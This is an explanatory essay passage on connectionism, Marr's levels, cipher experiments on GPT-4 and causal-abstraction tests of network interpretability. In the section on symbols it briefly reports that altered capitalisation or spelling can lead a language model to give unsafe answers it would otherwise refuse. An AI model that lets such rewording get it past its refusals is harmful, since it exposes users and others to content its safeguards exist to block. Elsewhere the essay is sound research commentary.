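Smolensky presented all of this as a hypothesis. In the same paper, he wrote that it was "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level thinking, and admitted that it would be a real defeat if they turned out to be mere implementations. The hypothesis also has trouble with Fodor and Pylyshyn's best example. If the rules of thought are only approximate, there should be people who can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, and no such person has been found. Smolensky accepted that connectionists would have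 to work out where symbolic rules hold and explain why. Until they had done so for systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn could reasonably say that their own theory explained it, while Smolensky's only allowed for it.

### Why implementation still matters

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation, and noted that several researchers had already tried to build networks with structured representations. But they denied that being a theory of implementation made connectionism irrelevant to psychology. They argued that it would be irrelevant only if the cognitive level were autonomous, meaning that one could explain thinking without describing how the brain carries it out.

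Their clearest example is the theory that people add two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and giving it to the first until the second reaches 0. This method always gives the right answer, but it takes a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, a sum most people can do in less than a second. Neurons are slow, and one common estimate was that a mental process lasting less than a second has time for about 100 consecutive steps. The speed of neurons therefore rules out this theory of how people add. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that nobody knows which events in the brain count as steps. But even if the real limit were 100 times higher, at 10,000 steps, the method would still be far too slow.

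Chater and Oaksford also used one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's defences against them. Critics had complained that Classical programs fail completely when a situation does not quite fit any of their rules, whereas people usually do something sensible. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a Classical system could activate several rules to different degrees, and that its response might then depend on its implementation. Chater and Oaksford observe that, if so, nobody can explain the behaviour without describing the implementation.

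Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this and still keep their theory of thought, since they believed behaviour resulted from both symbol processing and the physical medium. But explaining behaviour then requires an account of both. Chater and Oaksford argued that it was up to defenders of Classical theories to build a system that was fast, resistant to damage and able to cope with imperfect input. They did not prove that Classical theories would fail, and they admitted that the connectionist alternatives were embryonic.

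### Symbols as a description of the problem

Step 2 of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument held that only structured representations could explain systematic thought, and language models have changed the evidence for it. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks now do many of the things that once seemed to require a Classical mind. A language model can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to appear in its training data. Even for GPT-2, a small model by current standards, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data.

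Griffiths and colleagues use Marr's levels to accommodate both symbolic and neural network accounts. Logic, grammar and other symbolic systems are computational-level explanations because they describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve. Networks may give a better account of the mechanism that approximates the solution. If the approximation is good, the behaviour will look logical whether or not anything inside applies rules of logic, so logical behaviour is only weak evidence for such rules.

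This resolution depends partly on how the networks were trained. Language models learn from text, computer code and mathematics, which people produced using symbolic systems. But earlier networks trained on perfectly systematic examples often failed to generalise systematically, so the task alone cannot explain why newer ones do better. Griffiths and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to scale and to training procedures that make a network practise learning new tasks from a few examples. The results are also uneven. Changes in capitalisation or spelling can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise have refused to give. Language models also learn from trillions of words, while a child needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million.

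A network might also behave systematically because it has learned a symbolic system and runs it. Griffiths and colleagues leave this possibility open, and some findings suggest it. The induction circuit, for example, works on almost any tokens, so it resembles a rule with variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated such "mere implementation" as a fallback for connectionists in general, but for a trained network it is a claim about that particular network. Testing it requires checking whether the network's internal states play the roles that the symbolic theory assigns to them.

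### Predicting errors from the training task

The XOR network's task description was not enough to predict what would happen when the network went wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted errors from the task a system was trained on instead of the one it is currently doing. Biologists similarly explain back pain by viewing the human spine as an adaptation of a body plan for walking on four legs, which is strained by walking upright. McCoy and colleagues expected language models' training in next-word prediction, or autoregression, to affect their performance on other tasks.

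In one test, McCoy and colleagues used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding means moving every letter back by the same amount, which works equally well whether or not the message makes sense. They predicted that a language model would still do better when the decoded message was a likely sentence.

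Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The best output is one that fits the input well and is common to begin with. For a cipher, only one output fits, so how common it is should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will assign some probability to several outputs, and will then favour the common ones.

Some invented numbers show how large the advantage could be. With a shift of 13, "emit" becomes "rzvg". Suppose an unreliable decoder gives "emit" a fit of 0.9 and "time", which has the same letters, a fit of 0.1. If "time" is 20 times as common, multiplying fit by frequency gives it a score of 0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "emit", so the decoder picks the wrong word. When the true message is "time", the scores are 18 for "time" and 0.1 for "emit", so the decoder is almost certain to be right.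 A perfect decoder would always give the wrong word a fit of 0, so the frequencies would not matter.

For the experiment, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled most of the words to make a third, very unlikely set ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They gave the tests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. It showed similar differences on other tasks:

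| Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reverse the order of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Encode text with a shift of 13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |

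GPT-4's wrong answers also fit the explanation. It turned "Annathon" into the more familiar "Annabeth". With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer in internet text than a shift of 13, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Trouble with spelling is an unlikely cause, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

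McCoy and colleagues predicted these patterns without looking inside either model, and they say they are not claiming that the models calculate with Bayes' rule. In Marr's terms, their analysis is computational. But one of its premises, that the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, does not come from the task. Because the degree of imperfection depends on the model, the analysis predicts that likely sentences will be easier but not that the scores will be 51% and 13%. It also does not explain how GPT-4 decodes a message when it gets the answer right.

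Training on tasks other than next-word prediction may also lead a system to favour common answers, because doing so helps any system that has to guess from unclear evidence. People reading smudged handwriting, for example, also fill in likely words. A stronger test would compare models trained in different ways.

### Models that reason step by step

Later work partly provided such a test. *Embers of Autoregression* had mostly asked models for an immediate answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examined what happens when a model writes out its reasoning first. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on words from five probability groups, encoded with all 25 possible shifts. Writing out the steps improved accuracy significantly but left it far from perfect.

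*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) then tested o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. It did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same qualitative patterns. This suggests that extra training for reasoning does not remove the influence of probability. The result does not isolate next-word prediction as the cause of these patterns, because o1's training probably included it too.

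These results come from models from 2023 and 2024. Better models may make no mistakes on such simple ciphers, and researchers would then need harder tasks to test McCoy and colleagues' prediction. Perfect scores on the simple ciphers would not refute it, because it covers only which cases are harder for a model that still makes errors.

### Marr's levels applied to language models

In *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) treat the cipher experiments as one example of a general approach that matches each of Marr's levels with methods psychologists and neuroscientists use to study people and animals.

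| Level | Question about a language model | Kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem did training set, and what would an ideal solution look like? | Errors that the training task predicts; departures from the rules of probability |
| Algorithmic | What representations and processes does the model use? | Patterns of error; similarity judgments; word associations |
| Implementation | Which units and connections carry out the processes? | Changes to activations; sparse autoencoders; patterns across many units |

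The reported effect of probability is even larger for counting than for ciphers. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Researchers can also compare a model with an ideal reasoner, whose probabilities that something will and won't happen add up to 1. The estimates from GPT and Llama models systematically fail to do so.

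Behaviour can give clues about a network's internals at the algorithmic level. Models that process both images and text sometimes make a mistake that people also make when they have to take in several objects at once. Shown a red square and a blue circle, they may report a red circle. This suggests that the model represents colour and shape separately and processes several objects in parallel, so that it can attach a colour to the wrong shape. The inference is of the kind Rumelhart and McClelland supported when they argued that errors and difficulty are evidence about algorithms. It is indirect, because different mechanisms can produce similar mistakes, but it works on models whose owners keep the weights secret.

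Behaviour can also reveal associations that don't show up in a model's direct answers. GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when researchers asked it whether women are poor managers, but when they asked it to match words with names, it often linked "Julia" with "home" and "wedding", and "Ben" with "office" and "salary".

Ku and colleagues put induction heads at the implementation level because researchers found them by studying and removing parts of the network. But the explanation of the induction circuit is also algorithmic, since it lists the steps the circuit follows. The philosopher Eleni Angelou calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" because of this sort of problem. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) argues that where to draw the line between levels is usually a choice that needs justification.

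The leak does little damage if researchers use the levels only to sort questions. They can ask both what steps the induction circuit follows and which heads carry them out, without choosing one label for it. The leak becomes serious when someone uses a label to exclude evidence. Broadbent did this when he assigned distributed memory to the implementation level and concluded that psychological experiments could not bear on it.

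### Working from the top or the bottom

Marr recommended starting with the problem a system solves and working down to the mechanism. Rumelhart and McClelland did not object to this strategy, although they had worked differently themselves. One practical reason to use it for language models is that developers understand the training objective far better than the weights.

Ku and colleagues add that studying circuits alone has limits. Many abilities probably depend on patterns across large populations of units, which an investigator who studies only small groups could miss. They also point out that neuroscience has struggled to explain complex thought from the level of implementation, and suggest that research on networks may have the same difficulty. Circuits can also be narrow. Researchers have found a circuit that helps a model finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink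 to" with "Mary". According to Griffiths and colleagues, this circuit stops working after small changes to the sentence's grammar, although components of such circuits do reappear in other tasks.

These are good objections to explaining a whole model through its smallest parts, but researchers can study a model's internals without doing that. For example, they can study function vectors, the compact encodings of a task mentioned earlier. Inserting the function vector for opposites while a model is processing something else can make it produce opposites there too. Researchers have to look inside the network to find a function vector, but it summarises many units and represents something as general as a task.

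The cipher results show why both the task and the network's internals have to be studied. McCoy and colleagues could predict from the training task which messages GPT-4 would have trouble with. They could not tell whether it decodes the letters correctly and then substitutes a more familiar word, or guesses the sentence from a few letters and never decodes the rest, because either mechanism would favour likely sentences. A developer trying to fix the errors would want to know which it is, since the right answer is already present in the network only in the first case. To find out, someone would have to look for the decoded letters inside the model, change them, and see whether the answer changes to match.

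## When is a higher-level description true of a network?

Researchers can test whether a network carries out a given algorithm by changing its internal states and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) recommends it as a protection against "just-so" stories, which sound plausible but have no connection to a network's internal workings.

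### How the test works

The test needs a high-level model, which is an algorithm written as a few variables, each calculated from the inputs or from other variables. It also needs an alignment map, which specifies which internal states of the network stand for which variables. The researcher picks two inputs, called the base and the source, and then takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the source and record the state that stands for one of the variables.
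2. Run the network on the base, but replace that state with the recorded one and let the later layers continue from there. This replacement is called an interchange intervention.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, with the same variable set to the value it has on the source.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree for every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map, at least for the swaps tested.

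*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show where in the network each variable is represented. The usual version of the theory therefore requires the map to give each variable a separate part of the network's state.

Swapping a state is a stricter test than reading it. Networks can encode grammatical properties that they do not need for their task, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A researcher could read such a property accurately from the network's state, but swapping it would not change the output if the later layers do not use it.

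### Testing the XOR network

The XOR network has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x + y) and h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1), and its output is h1 − 2·h2. Two algorithms, "OR minus AND" and counting the ones, fit its table of values.

The algorithm "OR minus AND" has two variables, and the simplest alignment matches OR with h1 and AND with h2. On the base input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. Replacing h2 with its value on (0, 1), which is 0, makes the network's output 2 − 2·0 = 2. In the algorithm, the same swap leaves OR at 1 and changes AND to 0, so the predicted output is 1. The alignment fails because h1 also encodes AND, and the swap doesn't change h1.

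Now we align OR with h1 − h2 and keep AND aligned with h2. Changing AND must not change OR, so when the swap sets h2 to 0, it must also lower h1 from 2 to 1 to keep h1 − h2 at 1. The output is then 1 − 2·0 = 1, as predicted.

There are four possible bases and four possible sources, which makes 16 swaps for each variable. The results are the same whether the swapped variable is OR or AND:

| Alignment | Output after the example swap | Predicted output | Swaps that agree |
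|---|---|---|---|
| OR is h1, AND is h2 | 2 | 1 | 10 of 16 |
| OR is h1 − h2, AND is h2 | 1 | 1 | 16 of 16 |

This comparison uses the raw outputs. If any output above 0.5 counted as 1 and anything else as 0, the 2 would count as 1, and the faulty alignment would pass all 16 swaps, as the correct one does. Tests on language models usually compare only the highest-scoring answer, so they can miss errors in the same way.

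The simplest counting algorithm has a single variable, the number of ones, and answers 1 if that number is 1. We can align this variable with the whole hidden layer, so that the hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) stand for counts of 0, 1 and 2. The algorithm then passes every swap, even with raw outputs, but this means very little because replacing the whole hidden layer always gives the source's output. An algorithm whose only variable is the final answer would pass too.

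In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers. An algorithm with one variable for the whole sum had perfect accuracy at all 12 layers, including early layers that still represented the three numbers separately.

A more detailed counting algorithm can fail to describe the network. One such algorithm counts the ones, uses the count to work out the excess over one, and subtracts twice the excess from the count. The count corresponds to h1 and the excess to h2. Suppose the base input is (1, 1) and we replace the count with its value from (0, 1), which is 1. In the algorithm, this lowers the excess to 0, so the output is 1. In the network, h2 does not depend on h1, so it stays at 1 and the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The network therefore does not calculate the excess from the count.

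If the algorithm instead calculates the count and the excess separately from the inputs, it passes every swap. "OR minus AND" also passes every swap with the right alignment. Interventions on the network have exposed a wrong alignment and a wrong order of steps, but they cannot distinguish these two algorithms because both describe the same hidden state in different coordinates.

### Finding variables in trained networks

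In a large trained network, nobody knows in advance which combination of units to try, so a method called distributed alignment search learns the alignment map. It adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The standard version allows only rotations of the axes used to describe a layer's state, which keep the axes at right angles to one another.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a success of this method with a network trained to judge whether the relation between the objects is the same in two pairs. The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, because the objects match within each pair. It is also yes if the objects differ within both pairs. Psychologists have used versions of this task to test abstract thought in infants and animals, and chimpanzees can pass them. A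 natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the two within-pair comparisons to separate groups of units in the network, but they could match them to directions after rotating a layer.

A higher-level description is often only partly true of a network. When GPT-2 small added three numbers, Pîslar and colleagues could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the best description was that the model had added the first two numbers but not yet the third, and even this was only partly accurate. This order makes sense because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number, it can use the first but not the third.

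Pîslar and colleagues concluded that a layer can represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several algorithms and used each one only for the inputs it fitted. This raises accuracy, but may leave some inputs unexplained because none of the algorithms fits them. An algorithm can thus be a true description of what a network does with only some of its inputs.

### Why unrestricted maps make the test empty

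Rotations are a choice, and the theory itself allows much more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction the test loses its value. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs could be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
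- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has some alignment map that makes it a causal abstraction of the network, as long as swaps are only between states that inputs can produce.

The map in the proof works much like an enormous lookup table. Every input produces a distinct state in each layer, so the table can list any variable's value for each state, even if the network never calculates that variable. After a swap, the table converts the mixture of base and source into a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

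The XOR network does not meet the second assumption, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state. As a result, some algorithms fail under every map, including one that stores x and then compares it with y. If the base is (0, 1), swapping in x from (1, 0) should give 0, and swapping in x from (0, 1) itself should give 1. But the two sources have identical hidden states, so both swaps must give the same output.

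Language models probably offer less protection of this kind. Most are transformers, and Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored.

They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks as the maps. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, accuracy with rotations fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the two comparisons stopped being separate. With a more powerful map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where this happened. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

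The researchers tested language models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The alignment reached 100% accuracy for models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them after training, with lower accuracy.

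The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer map, accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training, even before that point. With a linear map, which can only rescale and add the activations, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

An untrained model has not learned who gets the mango, so a perfect score on that model must come largely from the map. These results also go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

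Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other form, but if they allow any map, success is uninformative. They have no principled way to choose a point in between.

Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store information non-linearly. These networks repeat a list of symbols and record each symbol's position by the size of its vector rather than its direction. But Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a non-linear variable with a demonstrated causal role. It is therefore reasonable to start with linear maps, although a negative result then shows only that the variable is not present in linear form.

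### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain why with an imaginary language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add one unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

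An example with invented numbers shows how this unit can make the test give a false result. Suppose the unit is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a second unit, which controls the verb, is −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one. The state is then (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". If we align a variable with the direction at 45 degrees between the two units and copy its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, we add 1 to both units. The state becomes (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. The subject's gender then seems to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

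What Sutter and colleagues call a parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They proved that a linear map can always use two such directions if the inputs form clusters that are separate enough.

They also found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Researchers had proposed that it uses a variable for carrying the 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the proposal is right, swapping "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible map, which also allowed a linear change in two dimensions, produced the expected changes with high accuracy.

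However, the model seems to depend very little on those two dimensions. Erasing them in the layer where the swaps worked best lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can compensate for missing parts.

Another reason for doubt is that the direction separating sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the analysis for real subject-verb agreement, the two corresponding directions could line up. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a description to be true.

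A stricter rule has a drawback too, because it can exclude accurate descriptions. In the XOR network, the change from h1 and h2 to h1 − h2 and h2 is linear but not a rotation, because the new axes are not at right angles. No rotation passes all the swaps for OR or for AND when the test compares raw outputs. A researcher who allowed only rotations would therefore reject "OR minus AND", even though it describes the network exactly.

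### One network, many explanations

Even when the maps are simple, a network can have many explanations that pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility. One of them computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

They first looked for circuits that could still compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. After excluding redundant mappings, they still had 159, with some for each algorithm.

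The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Median number of explanations | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect mappings of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least for up to four gates. Large models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations per task than these results suggest. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

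The circuit counts probably exaggerate the disagreement about what a network does, because a circuit qualifies if it gives the right outputs on its own, whether or not the network relies on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right outputs, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, since they are the same size.

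Swaps can distinguish between the descriptions in this example. If the network is given the input 1 but A's value is replaced with its value from the input 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is 1, whereas the circuit with only A outputs 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only B, so the only description that passes includes both units. Swaps don't rule out the 159 mappings, though, because those mappings had already passed their swaps.

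The evidence suggests that in larger models, alternative circuits are more common for some answers than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that they were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Two networks that behave alike may also need different explanations. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined 30 networks that read a sequence step by step and had all learned the same task perfectly. The study counted how many hidden units it had to swap for at least 90% of the swaps to work. It had to swap two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

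Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. For modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, a network can learn either of two algorithms that researchers have named "Clock" and "Pizza". Small changes in the training settings or starting weights can determine which one it learns, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Having more than one explanation is not a flaw in the method in this case, because the explanations are true of different networks.

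### From implementation to explanation

Philosophers encountered a similar problem before researchers applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple theories of computation are trivial, because almost any object runs almost any program if someone can freely choose which physical states stand for which steps of the program. Many philosophers replied that the object's causes and effects also have to match the program's. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about unrestricted maps as a stronger version of the old argument, because it applies even when the causes and effects match.

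They respond that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are permitted. They would permit very complicated ones, since a researcher can learn from even an awkward map how to control the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains the network's behaviour well.

An artificial circuit for the task with two pairs illustrates the difference. The circuit calculates the answer from all four objects in a single step. It also compares the first two objects, but doesn't use the result. A suitable map can still make it count as an implementation of the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. However, this map relies on strange interventions. To set the first comparison to "different", a researcher has to rewire the part that calculates the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that this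 circuit really uses the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about good explanation, which should help predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and the explanation is that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. The child should then also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. A description that relies on states that don't occur in the system's normal operation offers little basis for such predictions.

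Requiring a map to work on new inputs exposes some maps that score well without showing that the description is true of the network. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. But the maps that scored 100% on untrained models were also tested on new sentences, so the new inputs have to differ enough from the old ones. Geiger and colleagues stress that the complicated maps were hard to learn. This is true of one algorithm, which stored the first object and for which accuracy stayed at around 50%, but not of the untrained language models.

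There is also evidence that causal variables help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. They either checked whether the model had formed the key variables of an algorithm or predicted from the values of those variables. Both methods did better on unfamiliar inputs than methods that ignored causal roles. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price lay between two others, and the unfamiliar inputs could involve a different currency.

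An algorithm with a lower score can also be the better choice for prediction. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm on every input except one. A second algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, but the simple one may still predict more in new situations. Under the simple algorithm, a researcher can also say that the network misrepresents the odd input, whereas under the second, the network's response to that input counts as correct.

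### One true decomposition or several?

Even if several descriptions of a network pass these tests, one of them may be the real one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises has learned internal structure that provides a unique "ur-explanation" of its behaviour. They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the final outputs is not enough.

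*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes can call for different models of the same system, and rejects the assumption that there is one true decomposition. Biologists may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one model and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Similarly, the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. On this view, if broad features split into narrower ones, the method has not necessarily missed the true features.

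The XOR network supports the pluralists on one point. "OR minus AND" and "count minus twice the excess" can be translated into each other without loss, and both match the network's intermediate states exactly, so requiring a closer match to the activations would not separate them. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that a network's structure limits what researchers can truthfully say about it. The claims that h1 represents OR and that the network calculates the excess from the count are both false, however useful someone might find them.

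Pluralists therefore need a way to tell whether a level of description is a discovery or just a convenient choice. Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. If a single unit seems to carry a variable, researchers should check whether the other units carry it too. If a pattern across many units seems to matter, they should check whether a few units would be enough.

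Another recommendation is to look for what stays the same when the network changes. Researchers have found cases where a circuit's algorithm remained fairly stable during training and across model sizes, even though different components carried it out. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features, but together those features can still cover the same region of the network's state space. A list of components or individual features would not show this stability.

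The carry-one case and the untrained models suggest further checks. Researchers can fix the type of map and the way of comparing outputs before they start, and confirm that the same procedure fails on a network with random weights. They can also erase the states they find and see whether the behaviour gets worse. If a description passes these checks and predicts behaviour on new kinds of input, its success no longer depends on the preferences of the person who chose it.

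The choice of level also depends on how many networks the explanation has to cover. The alternative XOR network, which adds ReLU(x − y) to ReLU(y − x), has the same hidden state for (0, 0) and (1, 1). OR and the number of ones both differ between these inputs, so no alignment map can find either in that hidden layer. "OR minus AND" is therefore true of the original network but false of the alternative, and an explanation of both networks cannot mention OR or the count.

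## Does calling a behaviour emergent explain it?

A researcher can test the claim that a network computes "OR minus AND" by looking for the two variables and changing them. Reports about large networks are often less specific. They call an ability "emergent", and readers can't always tell whether the word explains the ability or only means that it was a surprise. This is partly because the word has several meanings.

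### What the word can mean

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same basic laws govern all matter, including brains, but denied that anyone could therefore work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 30 years before they explained it.

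Anderson's simplest example compares molecules of different sizes. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, as its nitrogen atom slips through the three hydrogen atoms and back. A similar molecule twice as heavy does this at a tenth of the rate, and nobody had seen a still heavier one do it at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules made by living things, with about 40 atoms, never turn inside out. Chemists can therefore sort sugars into left-handed and right-handed, a distinction that would be useless for a molecule that kept flipping. The same laws govern all these molecules, but describing the larger ones requires the new concept of handedness.

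In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of emergence. A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and that chemistry, biology and economics have no strongly emergent properties of their own.

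Another philosopher, Mark Bedau, calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by step-by-step simulation (*Weak Emergence*, Bedau, 1997). This definition doesn't mention surprise. Bedau illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, settles down after 1,103 steps, but it grows so irregularly that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it.

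*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, also by Bedau, describes a contrasting rule under which every cell comes alive regardless of its neighbours. Anyone can describe that grid after a million steps without running it, so nothing about it is weakly emergent. The difference does not depend on human limits, because even an impossibly fast calculator would have to go through the R pentomino's steps one by one.

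In discussions of AI, calling an ability "emergent" often means only that nobody programmed it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that developers design a network's basic structure and training algorithm, and that everything the network learns is emergent in this sense.

### If every weight is known

Several of these meanings can apply to a network even when a researcher can read all its weights.

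| Meaning of "emergent" | Does it apply to a network with known weights? |
|---|---|
| Knowing the basic laws is not enough to work out the whole (Anderson) | Usually, for large networks |
| Not deducible even in principle (Chalmers's strong emergence) | No, as far as behaviour is concerned |
| Unexpected, given the parts (Chalmers's weak emergence) | Yes, until people learn to expect it |
| Derivable only by simulation (Bedau's weak emergence) | Perhaps, but proof is rare |
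| Not programmed by anyone | Yes, for everything the network learned |

Strong emergence is the easiest kind to rule out. A network's behaviour is deducible from its weights, because a computer can use them to calculate the output for any input. If the network picks words at random, the weights still determine the probability of each word.

Bedau's definition is harder to apply. The XOR network fails it, because the rule "exactly one input is 1" gives every answer in the table without calculating the hidden units. A long text from a language model may pass, since each new token depends on all the earlier ones and there may be no quicker way to find the thousandth token than to generate the first 999. An experienced user can predict that the text will be grammatical, but Bedau does not count such predictions as derivations, because they rest on past observation and not on the rules of the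 parts. He also admits that for most systems with no known shortcut, nobody has proved that none exists.

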